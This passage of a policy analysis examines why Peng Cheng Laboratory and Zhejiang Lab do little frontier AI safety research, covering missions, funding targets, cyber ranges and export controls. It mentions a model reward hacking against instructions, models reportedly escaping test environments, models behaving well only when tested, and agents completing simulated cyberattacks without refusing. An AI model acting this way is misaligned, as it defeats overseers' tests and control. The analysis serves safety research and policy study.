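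Zhejiang Lab's most ambitious facility is the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a group of satellites that analyse data in space instead of sending all of it to the ground. The first 12 went into orbit in May 2025. Ground stations can receive only a limited amount of data, and according to Li Chao, the chief engineer, less than 10 per cent of most satellites' data can be used effectively. The 12 satellites together can do 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, about a 200th of Cloud Brain II's peak. They carried 10 AI models in February 2026. By July they carried 20, the largest with 8 billion parameters, according to the Hangzhou government's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026).

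The laboratory plans about 100 satellites by 2027 and about 1,000 by 2032. Li also hopes that an AI model in space will eventually manage the whole network. Someone would then have to decide what the model may do without permission, and how operators on the ground could override it when communication is slow or fails. These questions arise directly from the laboratory's main infrastructure project and are close to those that loss-of-control researchers study, although a satellite-management model may never count as a frontier model.

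### Whether the missions leave room for safety

The simplest explanation for the low output is that these are infrastructure laboratories, and nobody told them to work on frontier safety. The way they describe and organise their work mostly supports this. *鹏城实验室与高校联合培养博士研究生国家专项计划* describes Peng Cheng as established with central approval and lists 11 main fields for a joint doctoral programme in 2022, including underwater communication, integrated circuits, the Cloud Brain and display technology. None of the fields, as described there, is about AI safety. Since Peng Cheng ties doctoral research to its national tasks, a student who wanted to work on alignment would have needed to fit the subject into one of those tasks.

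In the laboratories' plans, anquan usually means security. Peng Cheng's basic research office for intelligent networks divides its research on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, into virtual networks, network intelligence and network security, and places privacy under network security. Zhang's plan of the digital reactor also has a box for anquan, which contains information security and data security. In *GeoGPT*, Xiang (2025) lists his unit at Zhejiang Lab as the "Research center for data hub and security", but he writes about extracting data about fossils.

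The best example is in Gao's presentation, which has several slides on security. Hospitals, banks, police forces and city governments have data that would be useful for training AI but are too sensitive to hand over, so Peng Cheng moves the program to the data. An outside developer first writes a program and tests it on a small or artificial sample. The program then runs on the full data in a closed computing environment and produces a result, such as a trained model. Reviewers check that the result contains no hidden private data before they release it.

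All five risks Gao lists for this system are ways data could leak or be stolen. The check doesn't cover whether the resulting model could be dangerous. The same arrangement could be useful for frontier safety, because a team testing whether a model can write malware also needs a closed environment, a record of what the model does and a review before anything leaves. Peng Cheng's engineers had much of the equipment for such tests, but they had designed it to protect data.

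Safety is largely absent from the laboratories' documented tasks, but the claim that their missions caused the lack of safety research is an inference. That inference is seriously weakened by how broadly both laboratories have interpreted their missions.

Peng Cheng's main mission concerns broadband and networks, but it also built a platform for radio astronomy. Zhejiang Lab began with networks and robots, and now trains models for geology, astronomy and human genomics. In their 2022 call for proposals, CCF and Zhejiang Lab justified the first topic, on representing knowledge from several media, partly by its importance for achieving "strong AI" (强人工智能), usually understood as AI with general, humanlike intelligence. Zhejiang Lab could also have funded a project on controlling such AI.

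A mission to build models for science doesn't exclude safety research either. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has a large safety programme, released a trillion-parameter scientific model in February 2026 (Shanghai government, *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model*, 2026). The missions of Peng Cheng and Zhejiang Lab probably explain what their staff work on by default, but not why no senior figure made a special effort for safety, when people evidently did for astronomy and geology.

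### The cost of studying their own models

Unlike most university groups, an infrastructure laboratory already has the computers and can examine every part of its own models. A safety study can require very little extra computing.

Peng Cheng Mind makes it possible to estimate how tiny. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6 calculations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about 2. If the model has *N* parameters, the developers train it on *T* tokens and safety testers have it generate *t* tokens, then

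$$\frac{\text{testing}}{\text{training}} \approx \frac{2Nt}{6NT} = \frac{t}{3T}$$

Suppose that the testers ask 10,000 dangerous questions and the average answer is 1,000 tokens long, so *t* is 10 million. With *T* at 1.5 trillion, testing takes about one 450,000th of the calculations that training took. Even a thousand rounds of such tests would add only about 0.2 per cent. (This leaves out the tokens in the questions, which would change little if they are short.)

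Running Mind or training it further also takes far fewer processors than the original training. According to Peng Cheng Laboratory, the 200-billion-parameter version can answer questions on 16 Ascend chips, less than 0.5 per cent of the number used for training, and the 7-billion-parameter version needs only one. Further training of the large model takes 144 chips, which is a substantial system for a university but only about 4 per cent of the number that trained Mind. That would be enough to try out alignment methods on the full model.

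Outside researchers can work even more cheaply. *Not a Monolith* (2026), a study of how AI agents based on Chinese models cooperate, used four models to produce 1,800 strategies. This cost $39.90 through a commercial service that didn't require an account with a Chinese cloud company.

Safety research needs people as well as computing. Someone has to write the questions and know the subject well enough to tell a dangerous answer from one that is only alarming. Interpretability needs specialists, and annotators for a method such as Safe RLHF need training and pay. A laboratory whose engineers are busy with chips and networks might not have these people, but it could hire them. Zhejiang Lab's 2025 internship was for designing new deep-learning or reinforcement-learning methods, and people with those skills could also work on alignment.

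The laboratories have the resources for at least modest safety studies on their own models. Their focus on infrastructure therefore better explains what they prioritize than what they are able to do.

### Weak models and few users

The laboratories may also do little frontier-safety research because their models don't create enough pressure to do it. A company whose chatbot serves millions of people has to worry about users who ask it for help with a weapon, and regulators, journalists and independent researchers may be looking for faults. A model that few people use, or that is far less capable than the best ones, attracts little of this attention.

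Peng Cheng Mind seems to fit this description. *Not a Monolith* uses models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu to represent the Chinese frontier. This selection was not a ranking, but the omission of both Peng Cheng and Zhejiang Lab is typical. Researchers could reach all four companies' models through one service, whereas they had to apply to try Mind. Peng Cheng's work in running DeepSeek's R1 also suggests that the Cloud Brain's users want other developers' models, at least for some purposes.

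It is uncertain how far behind Mind is, because no count of its users or recent test of its performance has been found, and its size doesn't settle the question. Shanghai AI Laboratory's new scientific model has about five times as many parameters as Mind but uses only about 22 billion of them at each step, because it activates 8 of its 512 specialised parts. Mind's description includes no such division, so it probably uses all 201 billion. Mind may do much more calculation per token than the Shanghai model and still give worse answers.

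Zhejiang Lab's GeoGPT opened to everyone in April 2025 and had served 55,000 geoscientists in 145 countries and regions by July 2026, according to Xinhua Silk Road. That is a large number for a specialised research tool, though small for a chatbot. It probably includes everyone who has ever used GeoGPT, so the number of regular users may be much lower.

GeoGPT's international audience created demands for oversight. In late 2024, before the general release, Zhejiang Lab's partners and experts helped form an independent governance committee. Its seven members, from countries including the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Brazil, oversee research integrity, privacy, fairness and scientific transparency. This committee and GeoGPT's executive committee decided when to open GeoGPT to all users, according to Deep-time Digital Earth (DDE), the international geoscience programme that inspired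 the model.

Critics have applied similar pressure. In *Open at the interface, closed at the core*, Cleverley, Errami and colleagues (2026) examine the claims of neutrality around GeoGPT and DDE, focusing on Africa. They worry about geological data because countries use it to assess their resources and negotiate with investors. These worries are reasonable for a geology model, and much more pressing for its users than the possibility that it will resist human control. Wide use can therefore lead a laboratory to set up serious oversight without leading it to do frontier-safety research.

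GeoGPT still raises a frontier-safety question because it inherits abilities from the general models it is built on. Those models' developers trained them to refuse some dangerous requests, and further training can weaken such refusals even when the new material is harmless. Researchers could test for this fairly simply by asking Qwen or DeepSeek's R1 the same dangerous questions before and after the geoscience training and comparing the answers. The laboratory would not need millions of users or its own frontier model to do this.

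The wider evidence also counts against the argument that the two laboratories do little safety research because their models are weak or little used. Most of the key groups in Concordia AI's 2024 list were at universities, which don't run popular chatbots. These groups could study other people's models, and some used models no larger than Peng Cheng Mind. A weak model can be useful for testing an alignment method or looking for the cause of a harmful answer, although it can't show what the strongest models can do. Low use and limited capability may have spared the two laboratories the commercial and public pressure that companies face. But university researchers work on safety without that pressure, usually because they find the subject interesting or can get funding and recognition for it.

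## How funding and assessment shape the research

Peng Cheng Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab have hundreds or thousands of staff, and the governments that fund them want to see results, whereas a professor can start a safety project with a small grant and a few students. If officials reward finished facilities, patents and working systems, a manager has little reason to fund research on whether a future model might escape human control. Public documents support parts of this explanation, but those found so far cover whole funding programmes or single projects, and none sets targets for either laboratory by name.

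### Who pays

Shenzhen's science and technology bureau, 深圳市科技创新局, plans to spend about 10 billion yuan in 2026. Slightly more than half, 5.31 billion, is for research "platforms", which include national and provincial laboratories, the city's own key laboratories and centres for trial production. The bureau gives no figure for Peng Cheng and does not disclose classified projects, so the laboratory's share of the 5.31 billion is unclear. Peng Cheng may also have income from the central government, the province or contracts.

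One of the bureau's goals for 2026 is to build a national laboratory to a high standard and get more "landmark" original results from it in fields such as 6G. The laboratory is probably Peng Cheng, the obvious candidate because it works on 6G, and this makes it more likely that Peng Cheng ranks as a national laboratory. The goal is fairly clear about the field but doesn't include a number of results. Another goal is to develop software and users for Chinese AI chips, which is close to what Peng Cheng does with the Cloud Brain. The bureau doesn't mention AI safety in any of its eight goals, although the last, on Party discipline, includes a general promise to prevent major risks in science and technology.

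A shortage of money is unlikely to be the main problem. Shenzhen's Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau (深圳市科技创新局) reported spending 4.51 billion yuan on laboratories and related facilities in 2024, and its 2026 budget for the same category is about 18 per cent higher. The city has not been cutting laboratory funding overall, though Peng Cheng's own budget may have moved differently.

It is unclear how much each of Zhejiang Lab's three founders now pays, or on what terms. The laboratory is a provincial public institution, so it probably gets steady provincial funding.

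The terms of a laboratory's funding matter as much as the amount. A laboratory with steady funding for salaries and equipment can let a few people work on alignment without asking anyone. If most of its money comes through individual projects, each team has to deliver what it promised, and a manager who moves people to other work puts the project at risk. Both laboratories probably have both kinds of funding, and knowing the proportions would make it much easier to judge how free their managers are.

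### What the funders count

In 2024, the Shenzhen bureau had the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen evaluate its research fund. The centre was also a partner in the cyberspace laboratory that Guangdong launched in 2017, so it had close ties to at least one likely recipient. Its staff scored the fund out of 100 for how the bureau chose projects and managed the money, what the projects produced and what benefits followed. The fund scored at least 90, which counted as "excellent".

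The evaluation indicates which results the city prefers to measure. It reports that the bureau spent 99.99 per cent of the fund's budget. It also reports that a research institution supported by the fund filed more international patent applications than any other research institution in the world, that Shenzhen won a record number of prizes, and that more than 200 of the city's scientists were on a list of highly cited researchers. The evaluators also looked at how many projects passed their final inspection and how many scientists the city had trained or attracted. The bureau separately reviews several hundred city key laboratories, with the stated aim of keeping the best and dropping the weakest. These laboratories are smaller than Peng Cheng, which may not be subject to the same procedure.

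A target table for a single institution can be much more specific. The Shanghai brain-science centre (上海脑科学与类脑研究中心) has a 2026 target table for a 3-million-yuan data platform. The centre must process 1,000 samples for other researchers, complete all planned construction, ensure all new equipment passes inspection and stay within budget. A similar table for Peng Cheng could easily include processors installed or hours of computing supplied, but it would include a safety study only if someone had specifically added one.

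No such table has been found for Peng Cheng or Zhejiang Lab. In 2021 the Shenzhen bureau's predecessor, 深圳市科技创新委员会, attached performance targets for its main projects to its budget, so its budget documents are one place to look. The rules that Guangdong and Zhejiang use to assess provincial laboratories would be more useful, because they could show how much weight officials give to papers, facilities and industrial use.

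### How a cybersecurity call sets its targets

The terms of individual projects are easier to examine because Chinese research ministries publish calls for proposals that include assessment targets (考核指标), the results that the winning team must deliver. One call, from the national megaproject on cybersecurity (*国家网络空间安全国家科技重大专项第三批项目申报指南*), covers ten topics and offers funding for 12 projects. The call doesn't name any grantees, and nothing connects Peng Cheng or Zhejiang Lab to the grant described below.

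The first topic starts from a threat: another state attacks the computer systems of the power grid or the police. The winning team must design a network that keeps its most important services running during the attack, isolates the damage and then rebuilds itself. Among other things, it must:

- recognise attack behaviour with at least 95 per cent accuracy;
- recover more than 10 terabytes of data within 30 minutes;
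- run a decoy network of at least 120 simulated nodes;
- isolate damage automatically in at least 85 per cent of cases;
- keep at least 95 per cent of core services available under extreme damage;
- demonstrate the system in at least five important settings.

The team has three years for the project, which the Ministry of Public Security helps manage. The central government pays its subsidy at the start, and the team must raise at least four yuan from other sources for every yuan of subsidy. Most of the other topics require much less matching money, some only about one yuan per yuan of subsidy.

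The recovery target is easy to check. Ten terabytes in 30 minutes is

$$\frac{10 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{1{,}800\ \text{seconds}} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes per second},$$

or 5.6 gigabytes a second. A tester can destroy the data, start a clock and see whether the system restores all of it in time.

Accuracy in recognising attacks is harder to interpret because it depends on what the tester puts in the sample. Suppose a network records a million events, of which 1,000 are attacks. A system that classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly will catch 950 attacks but also raise 49,950 false alarms, and its operators would soon stop paying attention. A system that never raised an alarm would miss every attack but still be right 99.9 per cent of the time. The call doesn't specify the mix of events or a limit on false alarms for this target, so someone has to settle both before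 the test means much. The call does limit false alarms to 2 per cent for a topic on internet routing.

The call allows changes to the research and the technical targets as the technology develops. This would help an AI team, since models can change a great deal in three years.

Enforcement can be strict. *“网络空间安全治理”重点专项2023年度项目申报指南*, an earlier call from a different national programme, offered up to 22 million yuan for a system to protect oil and gas pipelines from cyberattack. The winning team had to sign a "military order" (军令状), a pledge covering milestones, payments and penalties. Inspectors would check progress after one year and after two, and the funder would pay in stages and stop a project that was going badly. The project leader couldn't normally change jobs before the work was done. If the project failed because the team hadn't tried hard enough, the failure would go on its members'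 research-integrity records.

These conditions make sense for pipeline software, where the users know roughly what they need. They would discourage researchers from attempting a project whose most useful result might be that a promising alignment method doesn't work. But this was one special project, and the ordinary projects in the same call had targets but no pledge.

### An alignment proposal in the same form

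An alignment team could write a proposal much like the one for the power grid. The examples in the middle column below are invented, but each describes something researchers could measure.

| Cybersecurity target | Possible alignment target | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise attack behaviour with at least 95% accuracy | Find at least 95% of the hidden goals that another team has trained into test models | Whether the method also finds goals that nobody put there on purpose |
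| Recover 10 terabytes within 30 minutes | Stop a misbehaving agent and undo its changes within 30 minutes | Whether the operators would notice the misbehaviour in time |
| Keep at least 95% of core services available | Keep at least 95% of a model's score on ordinary tasks after safety training | Whether the training changed the model's aims or only its answers |
| Run a decoy network of 120 simulated nodes | Test an agent in 120 simulated workplaces | Whether the agent would behave the same way in a real one |
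| Demonstrate the system in five settings | Have five outside organisations use a monitoring system | Whether the system would work on a much more capable model |

Most of these projects would be worthwhile. The uncertainties in the last column are closer to what alignment researchers ultimately want to know. No team could honestly promise to resolve them in three years, because it can't test its method on models that don't exist yet.

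Rare failures cause another problem. Suppose that a team wants to show that a model behaves dangerously in less than a fraction *p* of cases, and it runs *n* independent tests without seeing a failure. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To bring this chance down to 5 per cent, the team needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

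For a failure rate of 5 per cent, 59 clean tests are enough. For a rate of one in a million, which might still be too high for a system with many users, the team needs about 3 million tests.

Testing a model takes far less computing power than training it, so computing power would not be the obstacle. But a person or another model has to judge the answers. The calculation is also valid only if the tests resemble real use. A model that recognised the tests and behaved well only during them could pass all 3 million and still be dangerous.

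Numerical targets favour safety work on benchmarks, monitoring systems and defences against jailbreaks over attempts to understand why a model behaves as it does or to develop methods for future systems.

Even so, Chinese funders have set numerical targets for very abstract work. In the 2023 call, a young scientists' project on the opinions of social-media users had to propose at least five "mechanisms" for how people online perceive emotion. Another, on the mathematical foundations of privacy protection, had to produce a sound version of a theoretical model, use it to verify at least five industrial techniques, and deliver one patent and two technical reports. An alignment theorist could surely promise five mechanisms too, so the requirement for numerical targets wouldn't in itself rule out the research, though the targets might be somewhat artificial.

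The cybersecurity megaproject has one target close to frontier safety. Under the topic on cloud computing, two teams must each build a system that can identify and block large models' abnormal behaviour with more than 90 per cent accuracy. The call doesn't define "abnormal". Since the topic is mainly about privacy and defence against attackers, the teams may concentrate on data leaks and manipulated models. If they also tested whether their systems could catch a model acting against its operators' wishes, part of the project would be loss-of-control research.

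### State money for frontier safety

Concordia AI found that, as of late 2023, China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research, either through the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), a main source of grants for basic research, or through government plans and pilot schemes. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) reported this finding. It also described the experience of Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who worked on interpretability. He estimated that he spent less than 30 per cent of his time on safety, partly because he couldn't get enough funding. He also wanted some assurance that safety research wouldn't hold back a researcher's career.

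The NSFC had just announced a small programme on the safety and evaluation of generative AI. It planned to fund six projects at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) each, according to Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025) in their *China x AI Reference list*, a guide to literature on Chinese AI policy. Applicants could choose among six subjects, two of them directly about AI safety: aligning large models with human values, and automatic evaluation of generative models.

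The whole programme came to 3 million yuan. The 2023 cybersecurity call offered 228 million for 19 tasks, and a single young-scientist project in that call received 2 million. A grant of 500,000 yuan is useful to a professor with two students, but it is too small for the director of a laboratory with thousands of employees to reorganise a department to get it. This may be one reason why university groups produce so many of China's safety papers, although no one has shown that these grants paid for them.

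There were other possible sources of funding besides this NSFC programme. Wagner and colleagues also list a 2023 NSFC programme on explainable AI, which partly covers interpretability, and a legal project led by Renmin University that covers topics including the assessment of AI safety risks. The legal project is part of a national AI megaproject. Outside estimates put the funding for each such megaproject at around 50 billion yuan, but the government publishes no official figures, and it is unclear how much goes to safety. Wagner and colleagues know of no systematic study of Chinese safety funding, and they suspect that AI laboratories spend more on safety than these grants indicate.

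By the end of 2023, authorities in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu had also introduced measures to promote large models or artificial general intelligence, and some of these measures called for research on aligning such systems with human intentions. Sixth Tone doesn't specify whether Guangdong's were among them. If they were, Peng Cheng's own province was encouraging alignment research, though this would matter much more if the province had put money behind it.

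These figures are now old, and the sums may have grown a lot since 2023. Concordia AI's regular brief of 15 October 2026 covered AI safety funding, among other topics. The direction of some other public funding is clearer. University of Marburg's *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) describes a recent NSFC call that supports AI for scientific discovery, including generative AI for fusion energy and biomanufacturing. The individual grants are fairly small, but Zhejiang Lab can apply for them without changing direction, while a safety team would have to start from scratch.

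Official views of risk may affect which projects get money. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that advanced AI could escape human control, but gave this risk a medium-to-low priority because it judged it unlikely in the near term. The think tank took misuse more seriously, and found that most of the coding models it tested had inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. If funders share this view, a proposal on AI-assisted hacking will have a better chance than one on power-seeking. That would suit Peng Cheng, which already has security staff and a cyber range, so a lack of research on AI-assisted hacking there would be harder to explain.

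### Less emphasis on papers

Chinese governments have been trying to change how they assess researchers. In its accounts for 2024, the Shenzhen bureau reports that it began a pilot reform and drew up separate measures for different kinds of scientific staff. Its 2026 budget says it wants to "speed up" a system based on ability, quality, practical results and contribution, so the reform was probably still unfinished.

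The evidence of the reform's effect is mixed. In the same evaluation that describes the reform, the bureau also celebrates highly cited scientists and patent applications, the sort of counts that such a system should make less important. By contrast, the two national cybersecurity calls require no academic papers. Teams have to deliver working systems, patents, technical standards and demonstrations with real users. But these are engineering projects, and their requirements might have been the same without the reform.

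A reform that rewards industrial results instead of papers could reduce the number of safety papers, rather than free researchers to work on difficult questions such as alignment. A researcher whose employer counts papers can write one on jailbreaks in a few months and get credit for it. If the employer counts systems that a power company has agreed to use, the same paper becomes a distraction. The reduction could be greatest at laboratories with many engineering projects, but there is no direct evidence that such a reform has had this effect at Peng Cheng or Zhejiang Lab.

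### The comparison with Shanghai

Assessment alone can't explain the difference between these two laboratories and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Shanghai laboratory is also state-backed, and there is no sign that the city has given up numerical targets. The brain-science centre with its 1,000 samples is under Shanghai's science and technology commission. University groups also have to satisfy funders and employers, yet they produce most of the safety research.

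Safety work is not especially hard to count. Shanghai AI Laboratory can report the number of questions in a benchmark such as SALAD-Bench, the number of models tested and the number of papers published. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, invited companies to register for a new round of safety assessments in 2026 (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). Officials who wanted measurable safety results from Peng Cheng or Zhejiang Lab could follow examples like these.

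The bigger difference is probably what officials ask for. Shanghai AI Laboratory has a recognised role in national discussions of AI risk. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a group whose vice-chairs come from CAICT, from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and from other state bodies, and at its first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists the members). A safety result helps the laboratory show that it is doing its job. At Peng Cheng, a safety result would be a welcome extra at best, because the city apparently wants landmark results in 6G.

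This is still an inference, because neither laboratory's own targets are available. Even if it is right, managers bear some responsibility, because a goal as loose as "landmark original results" doesn't prevent a director from supporting a small safety team, especially with steady funding. Officials could also require such work with a small change. In the cloud-computing topic, they added one target about abnormal model behaviour, and two security teams will have to meet it.

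## Peng Cheng's security work and its effect on publication

Peng Cheng Laboratory should be well placed to study how people could use AI models to attack computer networks. It has security specialists and what MERICS calls one of China's most sophisticated cyber ranges. Some of its partners belong to the military, so it may do such research and keep it secret.

### What the range simulates

Most cyber ranges consist of virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside real ones. Operators connect them into a copy of a network, let one team attack and another defend it, then delete the copy and start again. *Downrange* (Cary, 2022), a survey of Chinese ranges for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that Peng Cheng had ranges for industrial control systems (the computers that run factories and power grids), smart cars, cybersecurity development and AI.

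The smart-car range is a joint project with a vehicle research centre in Tianjin. Peng Cheng invited bids for the AI range's hardware in April 2020, and the cybersecurity company Qi An Xin won a contract to build the range. The purpose of the AI range is unclear. Security teams might use it to attack AI systems, such as a car's image recognition, or to let AI programs attack and defend ordinary networks. Language models were of little use for hacking in 2020, so Peng Cheng is very unlikely to have designed the range to test the AI agents of 2026.

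The range may be very large. H3C, a Chinese equipment maker, describes its work on a range for an unnamed national laboratory in the Greater Bay Area, the region around Shenzhen, Hong Kong and Macau. The laboratory wanted to simulate at least 50,000 network nodes and set up 10,000 virtual machines within an hour. H3C says the setup took 45 minutes and the range later reached 100,000 nodes. The laboratory is probably Peng Cheng, since both work on optical networks and 5G, but this is an inference from a supplier's advertising.

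Students are among the range's known users. Peng Cheng co-organises the Pengcheng Cup, a contest in which teams break into simulated networks, collect hidden "flags" for points and report how they got in. According to City University of Macau, which hosted a regional final of the fifth contest, the scenarios cover more than 20 sectors, including energy, finance and water. A team from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology won that final. In January 2021 Peng Cheng also held a competition with Sichuan University, the National Cybersecurity Center in Wuhan and a cybersecurity park in Qingdao.

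MERICS credits the range's creation to Fang Binxing (方滨兴), best known as the father of the Great Firewall, the system that blocks much of the foreign internet in China. In May 2023 he directed Peng Cheng's department of new networks, according to the Greater Bay Area Science Forum's *Fang Binxing* (2023). He also led a national engineering centre for "content security" and was a senior chief scientist at China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned company. The University of Macau's *Speaker Profile* lists his main research subjects as social networks, cyber ranges and the security of new technologies such as cloud computing. Given his background, his department would naturally work on anquan in the sense of security.

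### Military links and military use

Peng Cheng's military links are better documented than any military use of its range. Cary counted 21 universities, 13 research organisations and 25 companies among the laboratory's partners. They included the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army, and the Key Laboratory of Science and Technology for National Defense. Several state-owned defence companies were also partners, as were civilian institutions such as Peking University and Tsinghua.

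Cary inferred that the PLA might practise offensive operations on the range from its technical capabilities, the military partners and the connections of Li Jianhua, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who was associated with Peng Cheng. Li ran a PLA-affiliated laboratory that studied AI for both attack and defence, and in 2018 he wrote an article about how to develop cyber ranges. The university had also worked with China's security services.

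This is reasonable circumstantial evidence, but Cary doesn't identify a military exercise on the range, a contract for one, or a military unit that used the range. His wording also varies. He writes in the main text that the PLA "may" use the range, but in a summary box that state hacking teams are "likely" to use the laboratory actively.

MERICS reported in 2025 that the PLA "is believed" to practise offensive operations on the range. It doesn't say who believes this and may be relying on Cary, in which case the two sources rest on a single inference. MERICS adds that Fang has called for China to use AI to make cyberattacks more adaptable, secret and effective. His views make offensive research at Peng Cheng more plausible, but they don't show that it happens.

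The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported on leaked documents about a Chinese system for rehearsing operations on copies of adversaries' networks. The documents also covered how the system divided up and evaluated the operations. Similar records from Peng Cheng would be stronger evidence of offensive use and would settle the question.

Even if the PLA uses the range, that wouldn't explain why the laboratory has no visible safety group. Shanghai Jiao Tong University has some of the closest military ties of any partner Cary discusses, yet it had two of the 11 key groups on Concordia AI's 2024 list. Large institutions can evidently do military work in one department and publish on AI safety in another.

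### The Entity List designation

The United States added Peng Cheng to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports of controlled goods need a licence, on 6 January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) requires a licence to send Peng Cheng anything covered by US export regulations, and officials will normally refuse it.

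In the rule, the bureau gives the same grounds for seven Chinese organisations, including Peng Cheng and Ji Hua Laboratory, another provincial laboratory in Guangdong. It says they acquired or tried to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation. It also says they had "demonstrable ties" to activities such as developing hypersonic weapons and modelling weapons damage, or otherwise supported military-civil fusion, China's policy of bringing civilian research and industry into defence work.

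The listing doesn't show which of the seven organisations did what. Several work on optics, and some of the weapons-related grounds may apply mainly to organisations other than Peng Cheng. Peng Cheng's large computing system could be useful for modelling hypersonic flight, but the bureau doesn't publish its evidence. The bureau doesn't mention the cyber range either, so the listing doesn't confirm what Cary and MERICS suspect.

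China's Ministry of Commerce objected the next day. In a statement carried by Beijing Review's *China opposes addition of 11 firms in U.S. 'entity list'* (2025), it accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. The ministry dismissed the "so-called military-related grounds" in general terms and did not discuss Peng Cheng.

No public reply from the laboratory is known, although a thorough search of its Chinese announcements might find one. By contrast, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which was added to the list in March 2025, said it was "shocked" and asked Washington to reverse a decision it called baseless, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*.

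### Why network security need not lead to alignment

A laboratory with so many security experts might seem likely to take up AI alignment, but the two fields start from different problems.

Network security usually assumes that a system has a known function and that someone wants to interfere with it. For example, a controller at a waterworks should keep the pressure between two limits. If an intruder changes its instructions, the defenders can compare what the controller does with what it should do, find out how the intruder got in and restore the original program, without having to consider whether the controller has goals of its own.

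Alignment concerns the model itself. Its developers can't write down everything they want from it, so they train it on examples and scores, and it may learn something slightly different. It might then pursue the wrong goal even when the system is secure and nobody is attacking it. Restoring the original program wouldn't help, because the original would have the same flaw.

A test of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, shows the difference. The security research firm Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to get correct answers. Irregular called this reward hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. No intruder was involved, so a firewall would not have prevented it, and a tester who checked only the answers would have missed it.

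Some problems in network security are closely related to those in frontier safety. A dishonest employee has a valid password and permission to use the system, so defenders limit what any one person can do and keep records of it. Researchers can treat an AI model the same way, as an insider they don't fully trust.

Fang has worked on something similar for factories, as the last author of *Development of Security Protection Technologies for Industrial Control System* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The paper found that current protection relies mainly on a "self-defence mode", in which the system defends its own boundaries and inner layers. It proposed adding a "bodyguard mode" and a "limiter" that would guarantee a minimum of safety. If the limiter works roughly as its name suggests, it should keep working whatever the rest of the system does, and an engineer could try the same idea on an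 AI agent. This would be a form of what Bostrom calls capability control, and it would not improve the agent's goals.

China's regulators have begun to treat loss of control as a security problem. In September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, named "model-control risks" among five security challenges from AI. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that she pointed to recent incidents in which frontier models had escaped their test environments and entered real systems. Peng Cheng's security staff could now study loss of control as part of their own field, which they would have had less reason to do in 2022 or 2023.

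### Testing AI agents on a cyber range

Cybersecurity and frontier safety overlap most clearly when researchers test whether an AI agent can carry out a cyberattack by itself. They build a simulated network, give the agent access to one point in it and set a goal, such as reaching a protected file on another machine. They record how far the agent gets, reset the network and repeat the test. Cyber ranges already do most of this for human teams.

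In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for a model that anyone can download. It didn't refuse any of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios in a separate assessment, but the tests weren't identical, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

Counting a scenario as completed if the agent succeeds at least once can make an unreliable agent look quite capable. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of completing a scenario on each attempt has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. For a defender this is probably still the right measure, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

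Long attacks are hard because the agent has to get every stage right. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used a simulated network with 32 steps in its 2026 tests. Suppose that an agent has the same chance *p* of completing each step and that its first failure ends the attempt. Its chance of completing all 32 is *p*<sup>32</sup>, and the average number of steps it completes is

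$$\sum_{k=1}^{32} p^k = \frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p}$$

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

These figures are an illustration, not the institute's results. Real steps differ in difficulty, and an agent can often recover from a mistake. Still, a fairly small improvement at each step can turn an agent that almost never finishes into one that finishes half the time. Testers who recorded only complete attacks would get little warning of this, so counting completed steps is useful too.

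Peng Cheng could run such tests without building much. If a test network needed 50 virtual machines, a range that could set up 10,000 could hold 200 copies at once. GLM-5.3 is free to download. Range engineers also know how to isolate a simulated network, which is more important now that some models have escaped from tests. The laboratory would mainly need people who know how to build and assess AI agents.

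This expertise is clearly in demand, but that demand may pull researchers towards making AI better at hacking. In June 2026 the Chinese company 360 presented a tool that finds software vulnerabilities automatically, calling it China's answer to Anthropic's Mythos. The company claimed the tool had found 3,432 vulnerabilities. Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of these, about 3 per cent, and Reuters couldn't check the figures, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, described such AI as a national strategic asset for defence and attack.

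Peng Cheng's interests seem closer to 360's than to the UK institute's. Cary found that the laboratory was using its supercomputer to study how to apply AI to cybersecurity. Such a project might produce a better program for attack or defense without anyone asking whether a general-purpose model is too dangerous to release. The same experiment could answer that question too, but someone would have to ask it and publish the answer.

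### Secret research or no research

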